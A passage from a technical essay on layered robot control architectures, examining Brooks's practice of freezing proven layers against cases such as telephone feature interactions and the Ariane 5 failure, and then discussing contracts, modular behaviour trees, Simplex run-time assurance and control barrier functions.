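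The premise that nobody alters level 0 also needs qualifying. Between the two versions, Brooks split the module that drove the motors into Turn and Forward. He also changed the repulsive force from one that fell with the fifth power of distance to one that fell with the square, so doubling the distance to an obstacle cut its push to 1/4 instead of 1/32. The published level 0 was therefore not the original, though revising a prototype is normal.

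Brooks was also unhappy that the motor module in level 0 had an output that only level 2 used, which reported whether the robot was busy. The 1986 version still has this output, and without it level 2's Whenlook module could not detect that the robot was idle. A designer can leave level 0 untouched only if it already provides the signals that later layers will need, so the designer has to know something about those layers before freezing it.

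Finally, layers can affect each other without any wire between them. Brooks described Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans from desks and whose behaviours exchanged no messages. One behaviour drove the robot up to a can, and the arm behaviours began searching for the can when they detected that the wheels had stopped. This worked well, and the robot would even accept a can that a person placed in its hand. But if a designer later added a layer that made Herbert stop to let people pass, the arm would start searching at each stop, even though the new layer had not suppressed or inhibited anything in the arm's program.

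### What the robots did

Brooks reported that the physical robot had run by itself for "a number of hours" in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room without hitting any fixed or moving obstacles. He added that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly" and that a fast object or a very cluttered room might cause a collision.

A few hours is a short record for judging how often the robot collides. If collisions occur at random over time, the 3/n rule applies with hours in place of trials, so five hours without a collision would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.6 an hour, or one every 100 minutes. The trials also do not show how much of the success was due to the layers, because Brooks did not run a robot with a conventional controller in the same rooms.

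A simulation gives some evidence that the robot falls back to a lower layer as intended. With random errors of up to 5% in each turn and forward movement, the robot came close to each goal that level 2 set, and it went back to wandering when no further goals arrived. This is the easy case, because level 2 had finished its work rather than broken down.

One fault Brooks observed arose from the interaction of modules that were all working as designed. Sonar errors sometimes led level 2 to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot drove towards the goal until the push from the wall almost cancelled the goal's pull. The avoid module ignores any movement that would take less than a second, to prevent constant small adjustments, so it sent no command and the robot sat still.

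After a few seconds, Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and got it moving again by starting a new search for a free corridor. The robot had remained safe throughout, but without Whenlook it might have failed the liveness property that it eventually gets somewhere. Both the impossible goal and the recovery came from level 2, and testing level 0 more thoroughly would not have revealed the problem. Recovery is not certain either, because the new search uses the same sonars.

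Genghis, a six-legged walking robot that Brooks described in 1989, is a better test of whether designers can keep adding layers. Its first layer made it stand, and its second made it walk using simple reflexes. Whenever a leg lifted, one module swung it forward and another moved all the other legs back slightly to compensate. The legs on the ground pushed the body forward as they moved back, so the robot walked once a further module lifted the legs in a suitable order. These two layers took 32 state machines. Six more layers brought the total to 57 and enabled Genghis to cross rough ground and follow a slowly walking person. Brooks reported that each addition left the existing network unchanged.

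He also measured how much the body tilted as the robot crossed an obstacle five centimetres high, and reported the standard deviation of the tilt sensors' readings over 12 seconds.

| Stage of construction | Pitch (front to back) | Roll (side to side) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple walking | 3.59 | 0.62 |
| Force balancing added | 2.33 | 0.45 |
| Pitch stabilisation added | 1.92 | 0.46 |

Force balancing raises a leg slightly when the load on it is too great, which helps when the leg comes down on an obstacle. But when the whole body tilts steeply, the lower legs carry most of the weight. Force balancing then raises those legs, so the body sags and the tilt gets worse. Brooks left this layer unchanged and added two modules that detect a steep tilt and inhibit force balancing while the tilt lasts.

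The table shows that this worked, at least on one obstacle. But freezing left the flaw in force balancing in place, and the robot depends on a later layer to keep it in check. If that layer fails, Genghis falls back on a behaviour that its designer already knows to be wrong on steep ground.

Brooks wrote that there was "no a priori guarantee" that useful behaviour would always emerge from simple parts, and that designers were relying on expectations. One of the unsolved problems he listed was how to make more than about a dozen behaviour modules work together.

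### Evolution and animal brains

Part of the argument's appeal comes from biology. A nervous system has to keep working as it evolves, because every generation needs it to survive. Brooks presented the construction of Genghis, in which each network strictly extended the one before, as a possible model of this process.

The idea that brains are layered is much older than robotics. In 1884 the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson argued that the nervous system evolved by adding higher centres that suppress the lower ones but leave them intact, so that damage to a higher centre returns control to the one below. Prescott and Redgrave (1996), in *Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems*, found a close match between Brooks's architecture and the system that protects a rat from harm. (With a third colleague, they extended the comparison in *Layered control architectures in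 robots and vertebrates* (1999).)

At the bottom of the rat's system, circuits in the spinal cord and the lowest part of the brain pull a paw away from something hot. Above them, the midbrain responds to threats at a distance. The rat typically freezes if the threat is far off, runs if it is closer, and attacks if it is very near. Higher still, the amygdala learns that a harmless signal, such as a light or tone, predicts pain, and then triggers the same defensive reactions to it. At the top, the frontal cortex can learn that the signal no longer predicts pain.

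Prescott and Redgrave describe striking evidence from an experiment by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux. Researchers paired a tone with an electric shock until the tone alone frightened the animals. They then stopped the shocks, and over several weeks the fear disappeared. When the researchers damaged part of the frontal cortex, the fear returned at full strength the first time the tone sounded. The amygdala had evidently kept the association while the cortex continuously inhibited its output. This inhibition resembles the continuous messages that Brooks adopted for Genghis.

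The experiment supports the claim that a lower layer can keep working, unaltered, beneath a higher one that overrides it. It is less reassuring about what happens when the higher layer fails, because the behaviour that came back was fear of a tone that had been harmless for weeks. As with force balancing on Genghis, the lower layer worked as before, but its behaviour no longer suited the circumstances. The "sensible" behaviour that Brooks predicts therefore requires the lower layer's behaviour to be still appropriate when it returns, as well as intact.

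The match is imperfect in other ways. The amygdala keeps learning, whereas level 0 is fixed. It can also strengthen a startle reflex, while Brooks's wires only block or replace messages. The cortex combines sight and sound, which helps the midbrain respond to faint signals from the same place, so damage to the cortex weakens that response. In *Understanding Brain Functional Architecture Through Robotics*, Prescott and Wilson (2023) make the cautious claim that higher systems can be lost "without fully compromising lower ones", but that the reverse does not hold.

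Biology gives Brooks less support on the separate question of whether evolution built brains by leaving old parts alone. Cocks (2020), in *Your brain is not an onion with a tiny reptile inside*, quotes a psychology paper that calls it "a widespread misconception" that newer brain structures were added over older ones. A brain can work in layers without having evolved that way, since its lower parts may have changed along with the higher ones. Wilson and Prescott (2022), in *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, accept that the mammalian brain can be seen as a layered controller but write that how it came to be one "remains a puzzle". So although animal brains are reasonable evidence that layered control can work, they give little support for building it by freezing each layer.

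## How unchanged components have failed when something was added or changed around them

Evidence about freezing also comes from outside Brooks's laboratory, because engineers have often left a working component alone and built on it or around it. Three failures each contradict a different premise of his argument. On a simulated aircraft, designers had to alter the lower layers. In telephone networks, one feature could disable another without sending it any signal. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, software that had worked well on an earlier rocket shut down half a minute after lift-off. All three cases are known because they went wrong, so they show how freezing can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

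### A layered controller for a simulated aircraft

In 1991, Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone reported using Brooks's architecture to fly a simulated aircraft from take-off to landing. Their main complaint, which Gat quotes in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, was that the architecture is "not sufficiently modular". An upper layer works by interfering with the internal functions of the layers below, so its designer has to know how those layers work inside.

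Hartley and Pipitone found that even small changes to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle itself, meant redesigning the whole controller. Suppose a low layer keeps an aircraft's wings level. One module measures how far the aircraft is banking, another calculates a correction, and a third moves the control surfaces. A later layer turns the aircraft by suppressing the correction and substituting its own signal. If the designer merges two of the low modules, the turning layer's wire has nowhere to attach. If the aircraft becomes heavier and needs larger corrections, the turning layer's signals are too weak, and so is every manoeuvre that depends on turning.

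This violates the premise that nobody alters a lower layer once it works. Brooks treated leaving it alone as the designer's choice, but a change of vehicle can force an alteration, and each layer added on top makes that alteration harder. Brooks split level 0's motor module in two when the robot had only two or three layers. With ten layers wired into that module, the same improvement might have meant rebuilding most of the controller.

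Hartley and Pipitone also objected to the ranking of layers in Brooks's architecture, where a layer added later can override earlier ones. They found it sometimes "completely artificial" to call one behaviour higher than another, and they thought the lower layer should sometimes win. For instance, a layer that prevents stalling should overrule a navigation layer that demands too steep a climb. Gat pointed out that this criticism targets the architecture's only mechanism for combining behaviours.

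The evidence comes from two designers' experience with one simulated aircraft, and the passages Gat quotes contain no measurements. But the difficulty the designers describe follows from how the wires work, so it is likely to arise wherever upper layers connect to the inside of lower ones.

### Cutting the wires between modules

Brooks responded by removing most or all of the direct connections and letting behaviours "communicate through the world". Herbert, the can-collecting robot, worked this way. Its arm began searching when its wheels stopped. Hartley and Pipitone found the approach useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world can require different actions. An aircraft fifty metres above a runway must climb if it is taking off and descend if it is landing. The controller therefore has to remember which phase of flight it is in and pass that information to the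 behaviours that need it.

Herbert ran more than 40 independent behaviours on 24 processors, according to Jonathan Connell's report on the robot, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*. Gat called Herbert's abilities impressive but described the robot as "very unreliable", with no record of it ever retrieving a can from start to finish without a flaw. When Gat wrote, no other robot with Brooks's architecture had matched what Herbert could do.

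A robot can be unreliable even if each of its behaviours works well when tested alone. If fetching a can takes ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed in only about 35% of attempts.

Gat contrasted Herbert with two robots, Tooth and Rocky III, whose higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results. Brooks's Pathplan module had already guided Avoid in this way. Tooth, finished in 1989, had two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for foam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Rocky III did similar work outdoors. Both ran many dozens of trials without failing.

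The comparison favours advice over replacement, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Gat acknowledged that Herbert was far more ambitious, because it used a laser-based vision system to find its cans. Gat had also designed one of the rival architectures.

### Putting a sequencer in charge

Tooth and Rocky III could not change tasks unless somebody rewrote their programs. Around 1990, at least three research groups, working more or less independently, arrived at similar solutions, now called *three-layer architectures*. The layers differ in how they use memory:

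- The *controller* runs fast loops from sensors to motors, such as following a wall. It stores almost nothing, and whatever it does store soon expires.
- The *sequencer* chooses which of these behaviours should run and supplies their settings. It remembers what has happened so far.
- The *deliberator* handles slow calculations, such as planning a route, which depend on predictions.

The sequencer can switch a behaviour on or adjust its settings, but it doesn't connect to the behaviour's internal wiring. Gat also wanted each behaviour in the controller to "fail cognizantly", meaning that it should detect its own failures so that the sequencer can try something else.

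Gat's example is Alfred, which competed in a 1993 robot contest. Alfred's lowest layer was a safety routine that stopped the robot if an obstacle was very close, slowed it if an obstacle was further off, and let it speed up again only gradually. A sequencer above this layer worked through the tasks. Alfred came second at escaping from a furnished office and was the only robot to complete the other event, delivering coffee in a maze. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days. Reliable low-level behaviours made this possible, so the case supports part of Brooks's argument, provided that later code can use the lower layer without accessing its internals.

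The drawback is that one component, the sequencer, is now in charge of choosing the robot's behaviour. If it chooses the wrong one, the controller will carry it out correctly. A three-layer robot is therefore easier to extend partly because it is less decentralised.

### Brooks on coherence

Brooks tried to coordinate a robot's behaviours without a central chooser. His *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* sets three requirements for a robot with many behaviours. *Coherence* means the robot doesn't keep switching between inconsistent behaviours or run two that undermine each other. *Salience* means the active behaviours suit the situation, so the robot recharges when its batteries are low and not when they are full. *Adequacy* means the robot achieves its long-term goals, such as getting a floor clean. All three depend on how the whole robot behaves, so testing each layer separately cannot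 establish any of them.

He borrowed an idea from animal hormones for his test machine, Attila, a six-legged robot with 150 sensors. Any process on the robot can raise the level of a shared "condition", such as *panic* or *drowsiness*, on a scale from 0 to 15. The level then falls by a twelfth of a unit per second unless the programmer specifies otherwise. Conditions combine into "releasers", which act as the hormones. Each behaviour has an activation level that can depend on these releasers, and the behaviour switches on when that level passes a threshold. For example, Attila is more likely to react fearfully to a touch on its whisker after walking over rough ground.

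This helps with coherence, because the robot's overall state changes smoothly and many behaviours respond to it together. But it weakens two premises of the freezing argument. An inactive behaviour may stop some of its processes, so a lower layer doesn't necessarily keep running. A new behaviour can also affect an old one without a wire between them. If a designer adds a behaviour that raises *panic* to 15, the level takes three minutes to fall to zero, and during that time it may switch on or off old behaviours that the designer never considered.

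Brooks expected that most behaviours would not interfere with each other, so only a few would need the hormones. He acknowledged that the number of conditions and releasers had to stay fairly small, or "their interactions would become unwieldy". When he wrote, Attila had behaviours only for basic survival and walking, so he had not yet tested the scheme on the full range of tasks he planned.

### Two telephone features and one busy line

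Telephone companies had the same kind of problem on a much larger scale. Computer-controlled exchanges, which appeared in the 1960s, let them sell *features*, optional additions to the basic service. Developers usually built and tested each feature separately, and different people often built them at different times.

Call waiting plays a tone when someone rings a subscriber who is already on the telephone, and lets the subscriber switch to the new caller. Call forwarding on busy sends any call that arrives during another call to a different number. Each feature works correctly without the other. When a subscriber has both, the exchange can either forward the new call or play the tone, so one feature fails even though neither contains a mistake.

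Call forwarding sends nothing to call waiting, but it handles the incoming call, so call waiting has no call to announce. This contradicts the premise that one component can affect another only by sending signals that block or replace its messages.

Phone companies have to choose which feature takes priority, and they have chosen differently. According to Ziply Fiber's *Call Forward Busy*, customers with both call waiting and call forwarding get call waiting, and calls are forwarded only if they already have two callers on the line or have turned call waiting off. A Verizon manual for a business telephone system gives forwarding priority in a similar conflict.

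A priority rule determines which feature handles a call, but it doesn't restore both features' original behaviour. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a telephone exchange that ranks its features for busy lines and applies the highest-ranked one available. A lower-ranked feature may still be described as acting whenever the line is busy, although that stopped being true when somebody added a feature ranked above it.

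Some conflicts involve two subscribers. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, give the example of a subscriber, A, whose telephone blocks outgoing calls to C. A calls B, whose telephone is busy and forwards the call to C. If the call goes through, A reaches the number that A's telephone was supposed to block. Testing every combination of features on A's telephone would not reveal this conflict, because the forwarding feature is on B's.

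Two copies of the same feature can also conflict. Zave describes a feature that waits until two people's telephones are both free and then connects them. If Alice and Bob each activate it to reach the other, both copies start when the lines become free, and each finds a line in use. Both wait and then try again at the same moment, and this may repeat indefinitely, even though both telephones are free between attempts. As with the three alpha robots on the grid, every component follows its rules, but a liveness property fails.

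Calder and colleagues also describe a car safety feature that unlocks the doors in a crash so that passengers can get out and rescuers can get in. A thief can trigger it by hitting the front of a parked car, which defeats the feature that keeps the doors locked.

### Why detecting the conflicts is hard

Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight common telephone features. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had at least one known interaction, with 37 interactions in all. A hundred features would make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many to inspect by hand or cover with simple testing.

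One cause was the small number of signals that a telephone could send. Pressing the hook briefly sent a signal called a "flash", which call waiting used to switch between two callers. Three-way calling used the same signal to provide a dial tone for a new call, add the new person to the conversation or drop the last person added. The exchange usually avoided the ambiguity by switching one of the features off, so a subscriber who had paid for both had to learn when each would stop working.

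Calder and colleagues give a general test for whether two features interact. Suppose feature F₁ alone satisfies property φ₁, and feature F₂ alone satisfies φ₂. If the combined system violates either property, the features interact. A model checker can test for this, but because of state explosion, only a few of the methods they reviewed could search every possible run.

A more basic obstacle is that adding a feature is *non-monotonic*. It often makes false something that was true of the old system, usually on purpose, whereas in ordinary logic adding a fact never makes an old conclusion false. For example, "A person who rings a busy line hears the engaged tone" is true of the basic telephone service, and call waiting is designed to make it false. The same applies to control layers. A new layer that left every old property intact would change nothing, so the designer has to decide which properties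 may change and which must not, even if the old code is left alone.

Sometimes even a complete search could not identify a fault, because the right result depends on what people want. In one of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. Alice's calls should go on to Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary and is temporarily at Carol's desk, but they should stop at Bob's telephone if Alice is borrowing his office while he is away. The exchange cannot distinguish these situations. Zave also stresses that some interactions are useful, so prohibiting all of them would be a mistake.

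After about ten years of workshops, Calder and colleagues wrote that formal methods had greatly improved understanding of the problem and that contests between detection tools had turned up unexpected interactions. They therefore thought the pessimistic answer, that "the problem is still unresolved and we have failed thus far", was too simple. But most published tests used interactions already known to researchers, so they are weak evidence that a method will find new ones. A later position paper, *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, reports that detection has improved substantially but that too little is still known about which interactions occur in real systems.

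Calder and colleagues expected that it would become more important to detect conflicts during operation, because rival companies would keep the details of their features secret and many features would "meet for the first time on the network". In one such method, a program watches each call and assumes a conflict whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. It then tries the possible resolutions and picks one by priority. Many methods end the call, which Calder and colleagues thought might not be a bad solution, since one lost call is a minor annoyance. A robot carrying a load or a rocket in flight usually has no equally harmless way to stop.

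### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and was destroyed about 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the investigating board's report, traces the loss to software carried over from Ariane 4.

The rocket's *inertial reference system* used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The main computer used these measurements to steer, swivelling the nozzles of the engine and the boosters. The rocket carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup.

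The failure began in a part of the software that aligned the measuring instruments before launch. This function had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It calculated a number called BH, or horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot go above 32,767. When BH exceeded that limit, the conversion failed and the unit's computer shut down.

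| Time from main-engine ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The inertial units enter flight mode, and the alignment function starts a 50-second countdown |
| About 7 s | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 s | BH exceeds the limit in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 0.05 s later | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| Shortly afterwards | The main computer takes the active unit's error data for flight data and swings the nozzles to their extreme positions |
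| About 39 s | The rocket turns more than 20 degrees across the airflow, breaks up and triggers its self-destruct system |
| 47 s | The alignment function would have switched itself off |

The rocket had been flying correctly until then. The main computer ordered a large correction for a deviation that had not happened.

### Why nobody had protected the conversion

Programmers can guard a conversion so that a number that is too large doesn't stop the computer. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this error. They protected four and left three, including BH, unprotected because they wanted the inertial computer to use no more than 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that those three were either physically limited or well within the safe range.

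BH had an adequate margin on Ariane 4 because the rocket's path kept it below the limit during the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 accelerated faster and followed a different path, so its horizontal speed built up five times as quickly. If BH had reached, say, 8,000 on Ariane 4 and grew in proportion to speed, it would have reached 40,000 on Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial system's specification.

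The alignment function kept running after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let launch crews restart the countdown quickly after a halt in its last few seconds, instead of waiting 45 minutes or more for a normal realignment. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the function, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The board wrote that this was presumably because "it was not wise to make changes in software which worked well".

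The reasoning behind freezing assumes that the designer has debugged the component thoroughly, and that premise fails here. Debugging covers only the inputs that a component has met or that its designers have analysed. The inertial software was reliable on Ariane 4's trajectory, but that record gave no evidence of how it would handle values of BH that Ariane 4 never produced.

The backup unit offered no protection because the designers had planned for random hardware failures. If each unit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a launch, independently of the other, both would fail in only one launch in a million. But a design error affects both copies whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. The specification made matters worse by requiring a unit to shut down after any software error, on the assumption that the other would take over. Detecting a failure, as Gat recommended,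 is therefore not enough unless another component can respond safely.

### The test that would have found it

Engineers could have found the error on the ground by feeding the inertial unit simulated signals from Ariane 5's planned flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The supplier ran no such test, because the specification didn't include the trajectory.

The project also ran many simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 it had decided to use software models in them instead of the real inertial units. Engineers gave several reasons, including that the test equipment could not generate precise enough signals and that the real units should count as already qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments but saw a definite risk in treating a unit as validated because it had passed its own tests or flown on Ariane 4. A simulation with the real unit, or a detailed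 model of it, could have revealed the failure. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the actual software with the actual trajectory.

Leaving the software unchanged was defensible in itself, because any edit can introduce a new mistake. But testing it on the new trajectory would not have required any edits. The mistake was to rely on its earlier record instead of running that test.

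The board's recommendations included switching the alignment function off after lift-off, keeping sensors sending their best estimates after an error, and identifying every unstated assumption the software made about its inputs. The board also wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until accepted methods show it is correct, the opposite of what the project had assumed. ESA announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that the programme would act on all the recommendations, including simulating real trajectories on the inertial system's electronics.

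Ariane 5 had a central computer, so the accident is evidence about reusing proven components, not specifically about decentralised control. It still applies to Brooks's argument because he also treated a layer's past success as a reason to trust it in a system that would keep changing.

### What stayed the same and what changed

In all three cases, a component's code could remain the same and pass all its original tests while the result of running it changed. On the aircraft, a low layer still calculated its correction, but an upper layer could replace it before it reached the controls. On the busy line, call waiting never received the call it should have announced. On Ariane 5, the inertial software received data from a flight path that its designers had not analysed.

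Freezing a component fixes how it responds to each input and internal state, but not which inputs will arrive, whether its outputs will have their usual effect, or what else will act on the same motor, telephone line or rocket. Engineers can record these dependencies in a *contract*, which states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. For the inertial software, one line stating the highest safe value of BH would have let engineers check that limit against Ariane 5's trajectory before launch.

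## Conditions under which a guarantee survives new layers

Engineers reason about contracts with the *assume-guarantee rule*. Suppose a component guarantees property G whenever assumption A holds. If the rest of the system ensures A, then the whole system has property G. Freezing a proven layer preserves only the first premise, because each new layer becomes part of the rest of the system and could violate A. The proven layer keeps its guarantee only while A holds, so the designer has to check A again after each addition.

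Reasoning in which two components each rely on the other's guarantee can be sound for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Suppose two robots in a corridor each guarantee to stay in lane for the next second, provided the other has stayed in lane so far. If both start in lane, both stay in lane for the first second, then for the next, and so on. The same reasoning fails for liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. If two people at a doorway each promise to go through once the other has gone, both can keep their promises without either ever going through.

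### A braking layer that no longer stops the robot in time

Suppose a robot's lowest layer applies the brakes as soon as a sensor detects an obstacle. The sensor has a range of 2.5 metres, and the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second. A robot moving at speed v with deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels

v²/2a.

At 2 metres per second this comes to 2 metres, which leaves half a metre to spare. The designer tests the layer thoroughly and freezes it.

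Later, someone adds a layer that raises the cruising speed to 3 metres per second. The robot now needs 4.5 metres to stop but still sees only 2.5 metres ahead. The new layer does not edit, stop or override the braking layer, which reacts at the same moment and with the same force as before. The robot still reaches the obstacle at √(9 − 5) = 2 metres per second, its old cruising speed.

A contract for the braking layer would have listed what its guarantee depends on:

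- The robot travels no faster than √(2 × 1 × 2.5), or about 2.24 metres per second.
- The brakes deliver at least 1 metre per second squared. If a wet floor halved this, the robot would need 4 metres to stop even from its old speed.
- The obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second covers another 2 metres while it brakes from 2 metres per second.
- Braking starts almost at once. At the old speed, the spare half metre allows a delay of a quarter of a second.

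The designer of the faster layer then only has to compare 3 with 2.24. Listing the assumptions is harder than checking them, because nothing indicates when one is missing, as the engineers of Ariane 5 discovered.

### Modules with a fixed interface

Contracts do not determine which parts of a controller a designer can replace separately. Hartley and Pipitone could not change a low layer of their aircraft controller because upper layers connected to its internal parts. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) defines exactly which parts can be replaced separately in a class of controllers that includes behaviour trees.

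A *behaviour tree* is a branching program that chooses a robot's next action. Developers first used these trees to control video game characters, according to *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020). The robot runs the tree from the top many times a second. Each leaf checks a condition or performs an action, and returns "success", "failure" or "running". A *sequence* node tries its branches in order and moves to the next only when one succeeds, while a *fallback* node moves to the next only when one fails.

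For example, a cleaning robot could have a fallback node with two branches. The first is a sequence with the condition "battery below 10%?" followed by the action "recharge", and the second is the action "clean". When the battery is low, the condition succeeds and the robot recharges. Otherwise the first branch fails and the robot cleans. A whole branch returns the same three values as a single action, so a designer can replace "clean" with a large tree of cleaning behaviours without changing anything else.

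Biggar and colleagues extend this idea to a more general diagram, in which labelled arrows connect actions, with one starting point and no loops. At every update, the controller begins at the start and checks which value the action there returns. If an arrow carries that label, the controller follows it to the next action and repeats the check. If not, it performs the action it has reached. A *module* is a group of actions that meets two conditions:

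- Every arrow that enters the group from outside leads to the same action.
- If an arrow labelled r leaves the group for some outside action, then every action in the group has an arrow labelled r, and it leads either to that same outside action or to another action in the group.

The rest of the controller therefore depends only on the value the module returns, not on which action inside the module produced it. The module works like a function call, which starts at one place and returns to one place with a result.

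Any controller of this kind splits into nested modules in exactly one standard way. An algorithm finds all the modules in time at most proportional to n²k, where n is the number of actions and k is the number of labels. In a behaviour tree, the modules correspond to the subtrees.

Biggar and colleagues' main theorem is that changing a module has no wider effects than changing a single action. More exactly, for any method of checking such controllers, if a test is enough to show that replacing one action preserves correctness, the theorem provides a matching test for replacing a whole module. In one test they give, a new action can replace an old one if it returns each value that has an outgoing arrow in exactly the same situations and guarantees everything the old one guaranteed. A designer can apply the matching test to an old and a new module without rechecking the rest of the controller.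 If the new module passes, the controller still satisfies every specification it satisfied before.

Changing a module can still be harmful, since changing one action can ruin a controller. If a driving module guaranteed a speed of at most 2 metres per second and its replacement guarantees at most 3, the replacement fails the test. The designer then learns about the problem before the robot moves, if the old module's description included speed.

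### A solar-powered drone

Biggar and colleagues illustrate the method with a solar-powered drone that waits for a target location, flies there and takes a photograph. The specification has three parts:

- If the battery is empty, the drone is on the ground.
- In a storm, the drone is on the ground or at high altitude.
- The drone eventually takes its photograph.

The first two are safety properties and the third is a liveness property. The model also assumes that wind always precedes a storm, the battery falls one level at a time, bright light recharges it, and the weather eventually becomes calm and stays calm. Without the last assumption, endless storms could make the photograph impossible.

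The first controller checked the weather before the battery. An automatic checker found a run in which it was windy and the battery was low, so the drone climbed to avoid the weather and its battery ran out in the air. The researchers moved the battery check to the front. The checker then found a run in which the drone landed because its battery was low and never took off again, which was safe, but the drone took no photograph. The researchers added an action that makes the drone ascend, and the controller passed.

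Next they replaced a module of seven conditions and actions that dealt with battery, light and weather. They compared only the old and new modules, and the theorem guaranteed that the complete controller still met its specification. After a further replacement, the controller was simple enough to redraw as a behaviour tree with three return values besides "running".

Biggar and colleagues acknowledge that the saving here was modest because the replaced modules were not much smaller than the whole controller. They expect larger savings in larger systems. The saving also depends on where the changes fall. In the drone's controller, changes to the "go to" and "ascend" actions fit inside a module of two, but changes to "go to" and "photograph" affect a module of five. If the smallest module containing a change is the whole controller, the designer has to verify everything again.

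The theorem applies only to controllers without memory, which choose an action from the present situation alone. With such a controller, the cleaning robot leaves its charger as soon as the battery reaches 10%, uses a little power and goes straight back. To charge fully, it has to store the fact that it is charging. *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (2021) proves that behaviour trees without stored variables cannot in general reproduce a finite state machine using the same actions and conditions. The theorem also leaves out parallel branches, in which several actions run at once. It therefore doesn't cover Brooks's layers, because they consist of finite state machines, which have memory, and because these machines run in parallel.

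The guarantee also needs correct models of the actions. In the model, the drone's landing action puts it on the ground by the next step, even from high altitude. If a real descent took longer than the battery takes to fall from low to empty, the drone would lose power in the air, even though the proof's reasoning would still be valid.

### Letting the proven layer override the new one

Nobody can write such a model for some components, such as a large neural network that steers a vehicle. Designers can still use these components by reversing Brooks's order of priority, so that the old, proven layer overrides the new one. The *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s, does this with three parts. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes them as a high-performance controller that normally drives the system, a high-assurance controller that keeps it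 safe (perhaps slowly or clumsily), and a decision module that switches between the two. The decision module is a *run-time monitor*, a component that watches a running system and blocks or replaces actions that would break a stated rule.

The decision module depends on the set of *recoverable* states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as safe states from which the high-assurance controller can keep the system recoverable indefinitely. A common test is to work out what would happen if the new controller acted for one more time step and the high-assurance controller then took over.

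Suppose the braking robot is moving at 2 metres per second, 2.15 metres from an obstacle, and updates its commands every tenth of a second. The new controller commands it to hold speed. One step later the robot would be 1.95 metres away and would need 2 metres to stop, so the decision module rejects the command and applies the brakes immediately.

Unlike Brooks's architecture, Simplex protects against a higher layer that keeps sending bad commands, because its decision module checks every command, whatever produced it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the high-performance controller. Brooks wanted this benefit from freezing. However, the guarantee covers only the properties that the monitor enforces, so a new controller can be safe but still useless.

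*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the system is guaranteed to stay safe only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly, and that the original design handles faults only in the complex controller. The designer also has to define the recoverable set correctly. If the set is too large, the switch comes too late, and if it is too small, the proven controller interrupts work that was safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that finding a safe switching rule still depends on how well designers can describe this set.

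Two extensions reduce what a designer has to prove in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace the proof of the backup controller. In the general scheme that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the backup controller proposes a path to safety, and a monitor accepts the next command only if that path passes its check. If the backup fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one that passed. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adds contracts to the design and derives each component's switching rule from that component's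 assumptions about its surroundings.

### Safety filters

A Simplex switch replaces a command entirely. A *safety filter* changes it by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative outside them, and the filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger h is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at zero h may not fall at all. It follows that h(t) is never less than h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts safe stays safe. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard requirement on h, which is that in every state the machine must have some command available that satisfies the condition. Engineers call such an h a *control barrier function*.

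Hobbs and colleagues use a suitable h for a vehicle that can brake at 1 metre per second squared. With d as the distance to the obstacle and v as the speed towards it,

h = 2d − v².

This is zero when the stopping distance exactly equals the distance left. As the robot moves, d falls at rate v, and v changes at the commanded acceleration u, so dh/dt = −2v − 2vu. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

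u ≤ −1 + αh/2v.

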